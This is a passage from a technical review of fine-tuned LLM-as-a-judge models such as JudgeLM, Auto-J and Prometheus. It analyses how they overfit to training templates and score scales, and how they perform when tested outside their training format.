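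Auto-J's scores also show that a judge can learn a different scale from the one in its prompt. The prompt specifies 1 to 10, but only 7 of Auto-J's 960 single-answer training examples had a score above 7. When it graded 53 open models on AlpacaEval, a public set of test instructions, their average scores ranged only from 4.3 to 5.7. Even the top model, whose answers GPT-4 had preferred to those of an older OpenAI model 95.6% of the time, averaged 5.7. Auto-J's ranking closely matched GPT-4's leaderboard, with a rank correlation of 0.97, but none of the models would have reached a pass mark of 7.

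### Whether the ability to read instructions survives

With a constant template, an evaluator that memorises the template and one that follows its instructions can reach the same training loss, so the loss doesn't show which behaviour the evaluator learned. The outcome depends partly on the starting model. Vicuna and Llama-2-Chat, the starting models for JudgeLM and Auto-J, could already follow instructions to some extent, and training on a constant template might leave that ability intact. PandaLM started from LLaMA, which had not been trained to follow instructions, so it had less of that ability to preserve.

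Research on other tasks shows how quickly a model can lose the ability to respond to different prompts. In *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*, Wang, Si and colleagues (2022) trained mT5, a Google model with 13 billion weights, to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Every correct output was "True" or "False". After 300 steps of this training, the model also answered "True" or "False" to 90% of trivia questions, each given with a worked example in the prompt. After 500 steps, it did so for more than 99% of translation prompts.

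A model fine-tuned on one task can become tied to that task's format, which has been called format specialisation. In one experiment, the fine-tuned model's scores dropped to almost zero on six of eight other tasks. The other two tasks used the same format as the training task, and the score on one of them rose from 46.4 to 73.2.

Wang, Si and colleagues found that a model learned the format of a task before it learned the task itself. They shuffled the labels so that "True" and "False" no longer had anything to do with the sentences, which left only the format to learn. They then compared the weight changes computed from the shuffled data with those computed from the real data. At the start of training, the two pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity near 1, but after 400 steps the similarity had dropped to about 0.2. An evaluator may likewise learn the format of a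 verdict before it learns which verdict is right.

To remedy this, they stored the format outside the model. They first trained a soft prompt, a short series of numerical vectors placed before the input, while keeping the model's weights fixed. Then they fixed the soft prompt and trained the model. For a task with another format, the user removes the soft prompt. The model's accuracy on the training task was 92.8%, compared with 92.1% after ordinary fine-tuning, and its trivia score stayed at 17.6, whereas ordinary fine-tuning reduced it to 0.2.

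This is an extreme case, because the training outputs were single words and mT5 had no prior training on instructions. *Amuro and Char* (2024) fine-tuned versions of the open model OLMo from different stages of its initial training and found a milder effect. Matching the training format was crucial for the early versions, but later ones could still follow instructions even after fine-tuning on plain inputs and outputs.

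Studies disagree on whether fine-tuning makes models more sensitive to how a prompt is worded. *PAFT* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on fixed prompts severely reduces performance on unseen ones. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) found that conventionally tuned models were often more sensitive than their base models to misspelled, reworded or reformatted prompts. But Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, found the opposite in small models. Choi trained Qwen3 models to judge whether a passage answers a search query, using one fixed instruction, and tested them on paraphrases of it. The variation in performance between paraphrases fell by 54–71% in the versions with 1.7 and 4 billion weights, but the 8-billion-weight version showed no clear change.

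Choi's result is encouraging for anyone who wants to reword a prompt, but it can't show that the model still uses the instruction. All the paraphrases described the same task and required the same two labels, so a model that ignored the instruction completely would perform equally well on all of them.

### JudgeLM with and without a reference answer

JudgeLM tests this more directly by varying whether the prompt includes a reference answer, which should affect the verdict. It trains 7B models on 3,500 examples, with or without reference answers, and tests each model both ways. It uses the term "format bias" for a judge's poor performance when only one of the training and test prompts includes a reference answer.

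| Training prompts | Test prompts | Agreement with GPT-4 | Same verdict in both orders | Shifts towards first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reference | No reference | 75.9% | 73.5% | 19.8% |
| With reference | No reference | 75.7% | 73.4% | 20.9% |
| Mixed | No reference | 76.9% | 77.1% | 17.3% |
| No reference | With reference | 73.1% | 67.8% | 29.4% |
| With reference | With reference | 80.2% | 81.2% | 11.6% |
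| Mixed | With reference | 80.4% | 81.2% | 11.5% |

When the test included a reference, the model trained without one scored 7.1 points lower than the model trained with one, and favoured the first answer much more often. When the test had no reference, the two models were nearly equal. The figures therefore show harm almost entirely in one direction, although Zhu and colleagues describe the bias as running both ways.

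They argue that training without references pushes a judge to rely on its existing knowledge, while training with them pushes it to rely on outside information. The constant-template argument also fits, because a model trained without references has not been trained to use them, so the extra text may only interfere with its judgment.

JudgeLM's remedy is reference drop, the mixed training in the table. It removes the reference from some training examples at random and uses the verdict GPT-4 gave without it. Both with and without a reference, the resulting model did at least as well as the model trained specifically for that case. The loss argument predicts this, since whether a reference is present now affects the correct verdict.

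JudgeLM's developers call training with references "reference support". It raised agreement from 75.9% to 80.2% when the test prompts also had references. To reduce position bias, they added a copy of each training example with the two answers and their scores swapped. Swapping raised agreement only slightly, from 75.9% to 76.5%, but it raised the share of verdicts that stayed the same in both orders from 73.5% to 78.9%. Auto-J's developers also swapped their pairs.

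These ablations used a small model and a small part of the data. The full-size results suggest that making a judge more flexible lowers its agreement with GPT-4 on prompts without references. Trained on all 100,000 examples without references or swapping, the 7B, 13B and 33B models agreed with GPT-4 on 83.7%, 85.9% and 90.1% of these prompts. With all three remedies, the figures were 81.1%, 84.3% and 89.0%. The more flexible models were more consistent when the answers changed places, but agreement on this narrow test alone would favour the specialised models.

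Two extensions of JudgeLM give mixed evidence on whether it still followed its instructions after fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues changed the template to include three answers and ask for three scores, and the 33B model's rankings matched those from its pairwise comparisons 93.5% of the time. It had trained only on pairs, so it had evidently not memorised the number of scores to give. To grade a single answer, however, they used a practical workaround that made the task look like a pairwise comparison. They put a reference answer in the first position of the pairwise template, gave it a score of 10, and had JudgeLM supply the second score.

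Neither extension changed the 1-to-10 scale or the four qualities in the prompt. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (2024) later ran more demanding tests by adapting the evaluators' templates to other kinds of grading.

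## October 2023: Prometheus, free criteria on a fixed five-point scale

PandaLM, JudgeLM and Auto-J were trained to grade without reading varying criteria. Kim and colleagues built Prometheus, released in October 2023, to remove that limit. They trained the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama-2-Chat on 1,000 different rubrics. A user could then write a new rubric, for example on whether a reply is formal enough to send to a boss, and have replies scored against it. But every training rubric used the same scale from 1 to 5, with 5 the best, which makes Prometheus the clearest case of an evaluator whose user can choose the criterion but not the scale.

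### Building the Feedback Collection

The training data, called the Feedback Collection, started with 50 rubrics that the researchers wrote. They showed GPT-4 four of these at a time, picked at random, and asked it for a new one. They also had GPT-4 reword the new rubrics so that Prometheus would train on similar criteria in different words. Ten rounds of this produced 1,000 rubrics.

For each rubric, GPT-4 wrote 20 instructions that would test the quality it described, each with a reference answer that deserved a 5. It then wrote five more answers to each of the 20,000 instructions, one for each score, with feedback on each answer. This produced 100,000 graded answers, 20,000 at each score.

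The researchers chose the score for each training example before the answer was written. They gave GPT-4 a score, such as 2, and asked for an answer that would deserve it and feedback explaining why. The answer had to have as many sentences as the reference answer, so that Prometheus wouldn't learn to reward length. The feedback could not simply copy the rubric, and it had to end with "So the overall score is 2".

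Because GPT-4 wrote each answer to match a given score, the scores were easy to balance, which helps to avoid Auto-J's tendency to give few high scores. But each score in the Feedback Collection is the one GPT-4 was told to aim for, and an answer meant as a 2 may deserve a 3. When GPT-4 graded answers made in the same way without being shown the intended scores, its scores correlated with the intended ones at only 0.74.

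### What each part of the prompt adds

The prompt opens with a fixed task description that requires Prometheus to judge strictly by the rubric, write feedback, and then give a whole number from 1 to 5 after the marker [RESULT]. The instruction, the answer to be judged, the reference answer and the rubric follow. KAIST AI, one of the Korean institutions behind the project, gives an example on the model's download page about a client who is lonely and has had a bad day at work. The rubric asks whether the reply responds correctly to the client's emotions. A reply that misses them completely earns a 1, and one that usually reads them correctly but occasionally misjudges them earns a 3.

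The evaluator writes its feedback before the score so that the score can draw on it, since each token a model writes depends on the tokens before it. With a reference answer, the evaluator can compare two texts instead of solving the task itself.

Kim and colleagues trained several versions of the 7B model, each with one part missing. The table gives each version's Pearson correlation with scores from GPT-4. Feedback Bench is an in-domain test, where the comparison score is the one GPT-4 was told to aim for. Vicuna Bench consists of chatbots' answers to 80 ordinary questions, with handwritten rubrics.

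| Version of Prometheus-7B | Feedback Bench, training rubrics | Feedback Bench, new rubrics | Vicuna Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.860 | 0.847 | 0.457 |
| Without the rubric | 0.837 | 0.745 | 0.355 |
| Without written feedback | 0.668 | 0.673 | 0.413 |
| Without the reference answer | 0.642 | 0.626 | 0.349 |

Removing the reference answer hurt performance the most on all three tests. Prometheus therefore takes more work to use than it looks, because someone has to supply a top-scoring answer to every question.

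Removing the rubric made little difference on the training rubrics. GPT-4 wrote each instruction to suit one rubric, so Prometheus could probably infer the criterion from the instruction alone. On new rubrics, removing the rubric lowered the correlation by about 0.10, which is reasonable but not conclusive evidence that Prometheus uses the criterion. Each answer in the Feedback Collection belongs to a single rubric, so the model never saw in training that one answer can deserve a 5 for accuracy and a 2 for tone. The correlation without any rubric was still 0.745, which suggests that a model can do fairly well on this test by judging general quality against the reference.

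The value of written feedback is less certain. In *TRACT*, Chiang, Lee and Lukasik (2025) trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on the same 100,000 answers. The version trained only on the scores reached 0.890 on Feedback Bench, slightly better than the 0.872 of the version also trained to write feedback. On a test based on MT-Bench questions, however, the scores-only version reached 0.279 and the other 0.480. Learning to write feedback apparently helped the evaluator judge unfamiliar material, and the large in-domain drop that Kim and colleagues found may be specific to their setup.

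Training also taught Prometheus to write its scores in a form that a program could extract without special allowances. Untrained Llama-2-Chat often used some other form, such as "Score: 4 out of 5", and Kim and colleagues had trouble extracting its scores even after they made the extraction program more tolerant.

### Agreement with people and with GPT-4

The best-known result compares Prometheus with human raters on 45 answers, each with its own rubric. Prometheus-13B's scores correlated with the human scores at 0.897, GPT-4's at 0.882 and GPT-3.5-Turbo's at 0.392. The raters also preferred Prometheus's feedback to GPT-4's in about 59% of comparisons. When they rejected it, they did so mainly because it was too critical.

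Forty-five answers are enough to separate Prometheus from GPT-3.5 but not from GPT-4. If we treat the answers as independent, the 95% interval around Prometheus's 0.897 runs from about 0.82 to 0.94, and GPT-4's figure lies well inside it. The researchers also left out mathematics and code, where they acknowledge that GPT-4 is hard to beat. In one of their examples, a C++ program was supposed to count how often a given word appears in a file, but a bug made it count every word. GPT-4 identified the bug and gave the program a 3, while Prometheus praised its correctness and error handling and gave it a 5.

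The larger tests used GPT-4's scores as the standard. FLASK, the last column, is a set of 200 test prompts with 12 broad criteria.

| Judge | Feedback Bench, new rubrics | Vicuna Bench | MT-Bench | FLASK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat-13B | 0.450 | 0.211 | −0.020 | 0.265 |
| Llama-2-Chat-13B trained on 12 criteria | 0.454 | 0.307 | 0.417 | 0.517 |
| Prometheus-13B | 0.860 | 0.466 | 0.473 | 0.467 |
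| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.563 | 0.270 | 0.275 | 0.422 |
| GPT-4 | 0.743 | 0.925 | 0.952 | 0.835 |

In the first column, Prometheus beats GPT-4 at recovering the scores that GPT-4 was told to aim for when it wrote the answers. That doesn't make Prometheus the better judge, because it had trained on 100,000 answers written this way and had learned what GPT-4 produces when asked for an answer that deserves a 2. GPT-4 had to grade the answers without that training. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained on such data should naturally do better on it.

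The other three columns are a better guide to everyday use, and there Prometheus's correlation falls to about 0.47. GPT-4's figures in these columns only measure its agreement with itself on repeated runs. Kim and colleagues suspect that Prometheus's correlation falls because the Feedback Collection uses long, detailed scenarios, while the other tests ask short questions. The answers also differ, because chatbots' accidental mistakes may look quite unlike the ones GPT-4 plants on purpose. Even so, Prometheus was far ahead of its base model on every test, and ahead of GPT-3.5.

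The second row comes closest to testing whether the variety of training criteria matters. Kim and colleagues trained the same base model on 30,000 examples from FLASK, which has only 12 criteria. This model was hardly better than Llama without this training on Feedback Bench, but it beat Prometheus on FLASK, its in-domain test. The result fits the idea that an evaluator needs many criteria in training to handle a new one, but it doesn't isolate the cause, because the two training sets also differed in size and in the kind of instructions.

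### Steering by criterion and steering by scale

Prometheus's training examples varied in nearly everything a user might care about, including the criterion and the description of what earns each score. They all used the same five scores, with 5 the best. Kim and colleagues checked that the descriptions became steadily more positive in tone from 1 to 5, and treated this as a sign of good data.

Prometheus lost accuracy in training if it ignored the rubric, but not if it ignored the line that specifies the range, because the range was always the same.

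Users have a good deal of freedom in defining the five levels. *PARAM-1 BharatGen 2.9B Model* (2025), which describes an Indian language model, gives a rubric for subject-verb agreement in which a 3 means that 51% to 80% of the sentences are correct, a 4 means 81% to 99%, and a 5 means all of them. The prompt format would also allow a stricter rubric in which 90% earns only a 2. But users can't add a sixth level without leaving the format Prometheus learned. Later users have mostly worked within this limit. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) scored each answer on four criteria with the successor model, Prometheus 2, by running the official five-point prompt four times and changing only the rubric.

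### Asking for a different scale

If a user needs scores from 0 to 10, or a pass or fail, the obvious approach is to edit the prompt to ask for them.

LlamaIndex, a company that makes software for question-answering systems, tried this with the first Prometheus. In its *Evaluation using Prometheus model*, the prompt asks for YES or NO instead of a number. One check tests whether a source text supports a given answer, and another tests whether the answer fits both the question and the source. The sample outputs follow the requested format and end "So the overall score is NO", with NO replacing the number in the sentence Prometheus had learned from GPT-4.

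The verdicts were much less reassuring. On 44 questions about an essay, Prometheus disagreed with GPT-4 on 10 in the first check and 8 in the second. On 100 questions about a technical paper, it disagreed on 58 and 41. GPT-4 isn't always right, but in one case that LlamaIndex examined, Prometheus rejected an answer on the grounds that the source didn't mention the sizes of some models, when it did.

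The change of scale may not have caused the poor judgments. LlamaIndex also removed the reference answer, which the ablations had shown to be the most valuable part of the prompt, and added long source passages. The results do show that an evaluator can output a new set of labels and still judge badly.

### Converting the score afterwards

The safer approach is to leave the prompt alone and convert the result. A straight line takes a score s from the 1-to-5 scale to the 0-to-10 scale:

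Score out of ten = 10 × (s − 1) / 4

On a scale from 0 to 10, the five scores become 0, 2.5, 5, 7.5 and 10. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes another convention, which divides by the highest score, so a 4 becomes 8 out of 10 and the worst possible answer still gets 2. Either is defensible, but teams that use different conventions will publish different numbers for the same verdicts.

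To turn scores into pass or fail, the user can set a threshold, such as 4 or above, but the right threshold depends on the judge. LlamaIndex separately checked the correctness of answers to its 44 essay questions on the five-point scale. Prometheus gave a 4 or 5 to only 3 answers, while GPT-4, using a different prompt, gave at least a 4 to 38.

A judge that ranks answers well can still be mediocre at separating passes from fails at a fixed pass mark. *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026) compared a GPT model's scores with official pass or fail labels. A randomly chosen passing answer would score higher than a randomly chosen failing one about 91% of the time. But with the pass mark fixed at 3.0, agreement with the labels was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.589. A user with a sample of human verdicts can choose the threshold that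 matches them best. Converting scores to pass or fail also discards how far above the cutoff a passing answer was, as Cole (2026) points out in *Binarization Flattens the Score Space*.

A better way to get pass or fail from Prometheus is to write the pass mark into the rubric. The user describes levels 4 and 5 as grades of acceptable answer and levels 1 to 3 as grades of unacceptable answer, then counts a 4 or 5 as a pass. This applies the user's own definition of a pass and keeps the five-point format that Prometheus was trained on.

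### The expected score

A single whole number also hides how close the decision was. Before Prometheus writes its score, it assigns a probability to each of the five numbers. Suppose these are 0.2 for a 3, 0.5 for a 4 and 0.3 for a 5. Ordinary output would most likely be a 4. The expected score is the average of the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities:

E = 3 × 0.2 + 4 × 0.5 + 5 × 0.3 = 4.1

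The straight-line conversion turns 4.1 into 7.75 out of ten. A second answer might have probabilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1 for scores of 3, 4 and 5. Its most likely score is also 4, but its expected score is 3.7, or 6.75 out of ten. Using only the most likely score would give both answers 7.5, and *TrustJudge* (2025) identifies this loss of information as a main source of inconsistent comparisons between answers. If the user sets a pass mark of 4, the probabilities also give the chance of a pass, which is 0.8 for the first answer and 0.6 for the second.

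The user has to read the probabilities at the right place. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) warns that the first score in the output must be the final one and not part of a discussion. Prometheus poses a further problem because its feedback usually ends with "So the overall score is 4", followed by the marker and the official score. When the model writes the official score, it is in effect copying a number it has already written, so the probability of a 4 will be close to 1 and the expected score will add almost no information. Chiang and colleagues avoided this with their own evaluators by reading the probabilities immediately after the word "is".

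In their experiment, the expected score was clearly better. One of their models, trained in the ordinary way on feedback it had generated itself, reached an average correlation of 0.521 across four tests when it wrote its score and 0.617 when its expected score was used.

Written feedback can reduce the benefit of using expected scores, because after writing it the model often puts most of its probability on one score. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, had Prometheus 2 score pairs of answers from 1 to 9 and checked whether the better answer got the higher score. When the model wrote feedback first, using expected scores raised accuracy only from 64.3% to 64.6%. Without feedback, accuracy rose from 66.0% to 75.2%. Much of the gain came from breaking ties, which are common when a judge can give only a few different scores.

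An expected score computed after one piece of feedback is also only an estimate, because the score probabilities would have been different if Prometheus had described a different flaw. *G-VEval* (2024) writes the full expected score as an average over all the reasons the judge might have given, weighted by their probabilities. In practice, this means running the evaluator several times and averaging the results. Because many choices affect the final score, *JudgeMoE* (2026) recommends that researchers report the score range, the extraction rule and whether they used expected scores.

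### Why 7.75 is not the user's 7.75

Prometheus still uses a five-point scale when its expected score has decimals. In a rubric from Kim and colleagues on whether a non-expert can understand an answer, a 4 means that the answer is mostly clear and has only a few complex terms, and a 5 means that it has no jargon. A user who grades out of ten might make a finer distinction, giving a 7 to an answer with two unexplained terms and an 8 to an answer with one.

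When two answers both merit a 4 on the five-point rubric, Prometheus has no instructions for telling them apart. If both get an expected score of 4.1, both convert to 7.75 out of ten. A different formula wouldn't help, because it would also convert both scores to the same number. The user could fit a curve to some human scores out of ten, which would correct scores that are generally too high or too low, but the two answers would still get the same score.

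Even if the expected scores did differ, the decimals would reflect how Prometheus spreads probability across the five scores, not how many terms an answer leaves unexplained. A score of 7 out of ten corresponds to an expected score of 3.8. Prometheus could reach 3.8 by giving a 4 a probability of 0.8 and a 3 a probability of 0.2, or by giving a 5 a probability of 0.7 and a 1 a probability of 0.3. In the first case the answer is probably a little below a 4, and in the second it is either excellent or terrible.

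Converting a judge's scores to another scale can't replace having it grade on that scale, even when the definitions stay the same. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini grade the same answers on 13 different number ranges, then converted all the scores to a scale of 0 to 100. After conversion, 14.2% of the scores differed by more than 10 points from those it gave on a range of 0 to 5.

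A user who needs eleven separately defined scores, from 0 to 10, could extend the pass-or-fail method by using ten rubrics, one for each score from 1 to 10. With the rubric for 7, for example, Prometheus would judge whether the answer meets the definition of a 7 or better. The score would be the number of rubrics the answer passes. Every prompt would keep the five-point form, and the user would write every definition. However, each answer would require ten runs, and Prometheus could pass an answer at 8 but fail it at 7.

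## 2024: fine-tuned evaluators tested outside their training format

PandaLM, JudgeLM, Auto-J and Prometheus had mostly been tested in the formats they were trained on. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, first posted in March 2024 and published in 2025, Huang, Bu and colleagues ran the four evaluators on one another's tests. Evaluators that rivalled GPT-4 on their own tests did much worse when the scoring scheme changed. The researchers concluded that fine-tuning had turned each model into a "task-specific classifier", which sorts inputs into the categories of its training data and can no longer follow instructions in general. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the paper suggests, although the failures themselves are clear.

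### Swapping the tests

JudgeLM, PandaLM and Auto-J each come with a test set of answer pairs, while Prometheus's test set consists of single answers with rubrics. Huang and colleagues edited an evaluator's usual prompt as little as possible when adapting it to the other format. Prometheus's prompt for pairs showed two answers and asked for feedback followed by two whole numbers from 1 to 5. JudgeLM's prompt for single answers asked for one score instead of two.

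In the results table, MT-Bench is a test of two-turn conversations. DeepSeek-V3 is a large open model that its developers did not train specifically for grading.

| Judge | JudgeLM's pairs | PandaLM's pairs | Auto-J's pairs | Prometheus's single answers (correlation) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | 82.39% | 68.17% | 45.3% | 0.398 | 48.7% |
| PandaLM-7B | 66.44% | 68.97% | 40.0% | 0.417 | 55.2% |
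| Auto-J-13B | 77.79% | 72.17% | 53.6% | 0.614 | 51.7% |
| Prometheus-13B | 24.58% | 29.03% | 16.2% | 0.864 | 53.2% |
| Prometheus-13B, scoring each answer separately | 54.24% | 45.25% | 47.8% | – | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.23% | 75.97% | 57.0% | 0.734 | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.57% | 64.36% | 42.7% | 0.636 | – |
| GPT-4 | 84.24% | 75.78% | 56.9% | 0.742 | 66.9% |

Some of these figures differ from the developers' own, so they are best compared with one another.

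Prometheus's accuracy of 24.58% on JudgeLM's pairs is worse than guessing at random among three verdicts. But when Prometheus scored the two answers separately and the researchers compared the scores, its accuracy rose to 54.24%. So it could still tell better answers from worse ones to some extent, and much of the failure came from having to grade two at once. The prompt for pairs also left out the reference answer, which was the most valuable part of Prometheus's usual prompt.

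Scoring each answer separately helped most on Auto-J's test, where Prometheus rose from 16.2% to 47.8% and overtook both JudgeLM and GPT-3.5. That test requires the right verdict with the answers in both orders, and order can't bias a judge that sees only one answer at a time.

Performance also fell when the task changed from comparing pairs to scoring single answers. JudgeLM's scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.398 with the standard, compared with 0.742 for GPT-4. The difference in scales (ten points for JudgeLM, five for the standard) can't explain the gap, because a simple change of range doesn't affect Pearson's correlation.

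Performance dropped far less when the questions were new but the scheme was familiar. JudgeLM nearly matched PandaLM on PandaLM's own pairs, and Auto-J beat PandaLM by three points. Auto-J, the only one of the three trained on both pairs and single answers, was also the only one to do reasonably well on single answers. It was larger than the other two and started from a different base model, so its training may not fully explain that result.

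*On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) tested fine-tuned judges on new answers to questions from their training set and to questions outside it. Nearly all the judges were less accurate on the unseen questions.

The cross-tests show that skill in one scheme did not carry over to another. They do not show whether fine-tuning destroyed an ability, because the table has no results for the models before fine-tuning. Kim and colleagues had earlier measured a correlation of 0.450 on Prometheus's new rubrics for Llama-2-Chat-13B without evaluator training. JudgeLM's figure for new rubrics is 0.384, which is not much lower, and its base model was smaller, so it may never have been good at scoring single answers.

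On MT-Bench, all four evaluators scored at least 11 points below GPT-4. PandaLM scored highest of the four, although it was one of the weaker evaluators on single-turn pairs. The length of these comparisons may have hurt the models with short context windows as much as the unfamiliar layout did.

### Polished answers and named criteria

Huang and colleagues also ran the evaluators on LLMBar, whose Adversarial set pairs each correct answer with a wrong one that tends to look better. The table adds Llama-2-70B-Chat, which Zeng and colleagues had tested without training it as a judge. The Adversarial figures are averages over four subsets.

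| Judge | Natural | Adversarial | Adversarial pairs built from a similar instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | 62.0% | 31.1% | 23.1% |
| PandaLM-7B | 59.0% | 26.7% | 16.5% |
| Auto-J-13B | 70.0% | 28.3% | 20.9% |
| Prometheus-7B | 53.0% | 25.0% | 22.4% |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat, prompted | 77.0% | 32.6% | 19.0% |
| GPT-4, prompted | 93.5% | 73.1% | 64.2% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuned evaluators are severely biased towards superficial quality. That is a fair reading of the scores, but fine-tuning probably didn't cause the bias, because Llama 2 had it too and did no better than the evaluators on the pairs built from a similar instruction.

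More likely, fine-tuning didn't remove the bias. In everyday training pairs, the more polished answer is often the better one, so an evaluator can get most verdicts right without checking the instruction. The comparison with Llama 2 is rough because Llama 2 was much larger and had to choose an answer, while some evaluators could declare a tie and lose the point.

The researchers next tested whether an evaluator would grade one named quality when told to. They used HaluEval to test whether it could spot made-up facts, ToxicChat for toxic messages and SALAD-Bench for safety. They ran Auto-J and Prometheus with their original prompts and again with prompts that named the quality.

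| Test | Auto-J, original prompt | Auto-J, named quality | Prometheus-7B, original prompt | Prometheus-7B, named quality | GPT-4, named quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval, questions | 59.60% | 58.30% | 48.90% | 47.90% | 72.50% |
| HaluEval, summaries | 53.47% | 53.10% | 46.60% | 44.50% | 72.00% |
| HaluEval, dialogue | 64.50% | 63.10% | 53.40% | 51.00% | 84.50% |
| ToxicChat | 87.70% | 87.40% | 81.20% | 77.10% | 94.50% |
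| SALAD-Bench | 71.77% | 86.88% | – | – | 98.75% |

Huang and colleagues write that performance stayed "roughly the same" and infer that both evaluators had lost their general ability to understand instructions. The first four rows fit that description, but in the last row, on SALAD-Bench, naming the quality raised Auto-J's accuracy by 15 points.

The difference may come from how much the prompts changed. For HaluEval, the new prompt only told Auto-J to grade "about factuality" and to rate the factuality of the response. For SALAD-Bench, the new prompt defined an unsafe response, with examples such as insults and threats, and removed the option of a tie. Part of the gain may have come from removing ties, but that would still mean Auto-J followed the edited instruction rather than ignoring its prompt.

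HaluEval is also a poor test of whether a judge uses the criterion. A judge that lacks the relevant facts will miss a false claim however clearly the prompt specifies factuality. GPT-3.5 scored 57.50% on the questions, slightly below Auto-J. The paper doesn't include a run of GPT-4 with the original prompts, which would have shown how much a capable judge gains from the added words.

Prometheus's results are harder to excuse because Kim and colleagues built it to grade by the user's own criterion. Giving it a rubric for the quality being tested lowered its accuracy on all four tests. The drops on HaluEval are small and occur near chance level, but the four-point drop on ToxicChat suggests that Prometheus does not apply its rubric reliably.

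### Requests to reason first

JudgeLM and PandaLM normally give their verdict first and then explain it. When Huang and colleagues prompted them to explain first, both models still gave the verdict first, which is the most direct evidence that the evaluators ignored instructions. Their accuracy barely changed, as one would expect if the output stayed the same. On PandaLM's test, JudgeLM fell from 68.17% to 68.03% and PandaLM from 68.97% to 68.03%. GPT-3.5, given the same kind of request, rose from 64.36% to 69.97%.

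Both evaluators were trained on examples that always used one output order, and a constant template like that should produce this behavior. The researchers could see it directly in the text rather than inferring it from an accuracy figure.

Adding worked examples of grading to the prompt has a less clear effect. It reduced JudgeLM's accuracy on PandaLM's pairs from 68.17% to 41.14% and left PandaLM's accuracy unchanged. Results for the closed models were also mixed, although Huang and colleagues contrast them with the fine-tuned judges and describe them as improving by a large margin with both techniques. Worked examples raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 64.36% to 70.67% on PandaLM's pairs but lowered it from 72.57% to 69.38% on JudgeLM's, and they lowered GPT-4's from 75.78% to 64.86%.

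The researchers then tried training an evaluator to reason before scoring. They fine-tuned three versions of JudgeLM-7B, one on scores alone, one with GPT-4's original explanations moved in front of the scores, and one with explanations written by o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model.

| Training data | JudgeLM's pairs | PandaLM's pairs | Auto-J's pairs | SALAD-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
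| Scores only | 82.74% | 72.67% | 44.25% | 85.57% |
| GPT-4's explanations first | 82.26% | 70.77% | 41.45% | 75.15% |
| o1-preview's explanations first | 77.96% | 66.46% | 37.90% | 72.39% |

The explanations lowered accuracy on every test, and those from the stronger model lowered it most. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that even high-quality reasoning doesn't help a fine-tuned evaluator. But o1-preview already had the scores when it wrote its explanations, so it was justifying a known verdict, which is a different skill from working one out. A 7B model that imitates such text may learn to argue for whichever score it already leans towards. The experiment provides little evidence about judges that learn to reason their way to a verdict.

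### Three models trained on the same verdicts

To test the claim that a fine-tuned evaluator is really a classifier, Huang and colleagues trained three new models on each evaluator's data. The first was an ordinary Vicuna-7B, which writes its verdict as text. The second was the same Vicuna with its output layer replaced, so that it could only choose a verdict or return a number. The third was DeBERTa, a model about 20 times smaller that labels text but doesn't write it.

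The two Vicunas differ less than it may seem. Just before producing an output, the model has summarised the prompt as a list of numbers, h. The probability of output k is:

p(k) = exp(w_k · h) / Σ exp(w_j · h)

Each w is a list of learned weights for one possible output, and the sum runs over all possible outputs. These are the tens of thousands of tokens in the vocabulary for the Vicuna that generates text, and the few allowed verdicts for the Vicuna that classifies pairs. If the generating model has learned to begin every reply with a verdict, nearly all the probability for its first token falls on a handful of tokens, and its calculation is much the same as the classifier's.

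| Model | JudgeLM's pairs | PandaLM's pairs | Auto-J's pairs | Prometheus's single answers (correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, writing | 82.44% | 72.37% | 47.6% | 0.826 |
| Vicuna, classifying | 82.16% | 70.87% | 46.8% | 0.846 |
| DeBERTa, classifying | 81.30% | 72.27% | 31.7% | 0.835 |

On three of the four tests, the large model's ability to write text gave it almost no advantage over DeBERTa. DeBERTa fell well behind on the fourth, Auto-J's pairs, probably because many of them exceed the 512 tokens it can read. The small classifier was therefore no substitute for the larger models when the answers were long.

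The three models also agreed with one another more than with GPT-4. On JudgeLM's test, any two of them had an F1 score between 82.7 and 84.5, while each scored about 65 against GPT-4. (F1 measures the overlap between two sets of labels, and 100 is a perfect match.) On Prometheus's test, their scores correlated with one another at 0.95 or higher and with GPT-4's at about 0.63.

The three models agreed more often than their accuracy alone would explain. Two judges that are each right 82% of the time, and make their mistakes independently, would agree on about 69% of three-way verdicts. The three models were therefore making many of the same mistakes. They presumably learned these from the same training data, since GPT-4 was about as accurate on JudgeLM's pairs but didn't share the mistakes.

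The experiment shows that a classifier can pass an in-domain test, but not that the generative judge has become a classifier. All these comparisons used familiar prompts, and two models that give the same verdicts on those can still behave differently when the prompt changes. JudgeLM-33B's success at scoring three answers at once is evidence that it has not become a classifier, since a model with a fixed set of pairwise verdicts could not do that.

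"Overfitted to a format" describes these results better than "classifier". JudgeLM and PandaLM could not change the order of their output, and Prometheus could barely grade pairs of responses. Auto-J switched between grading schemes fairly well and responded to at least one rewritten criterion.

The evaluators' base models were also weak by the standards of 2025, when the paper appeared. The published version adds DeepSeek-V3, whose scores are within a point of GPT-4's on PandaLM's and Auto-J's pairs and 5 points lower on JudgeLM's. On single answers, the two models' correlations were 0.734 and 0.742. According to the paper's subtitle, a fine-tuned judge is not a general substitute for GPT-4, but these results suggest that by 2025 a prompted open model nearly was, as long as it was large, recent and not tied to one grading template.

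### CascadedEval: sending the doubtful half to GPT-4

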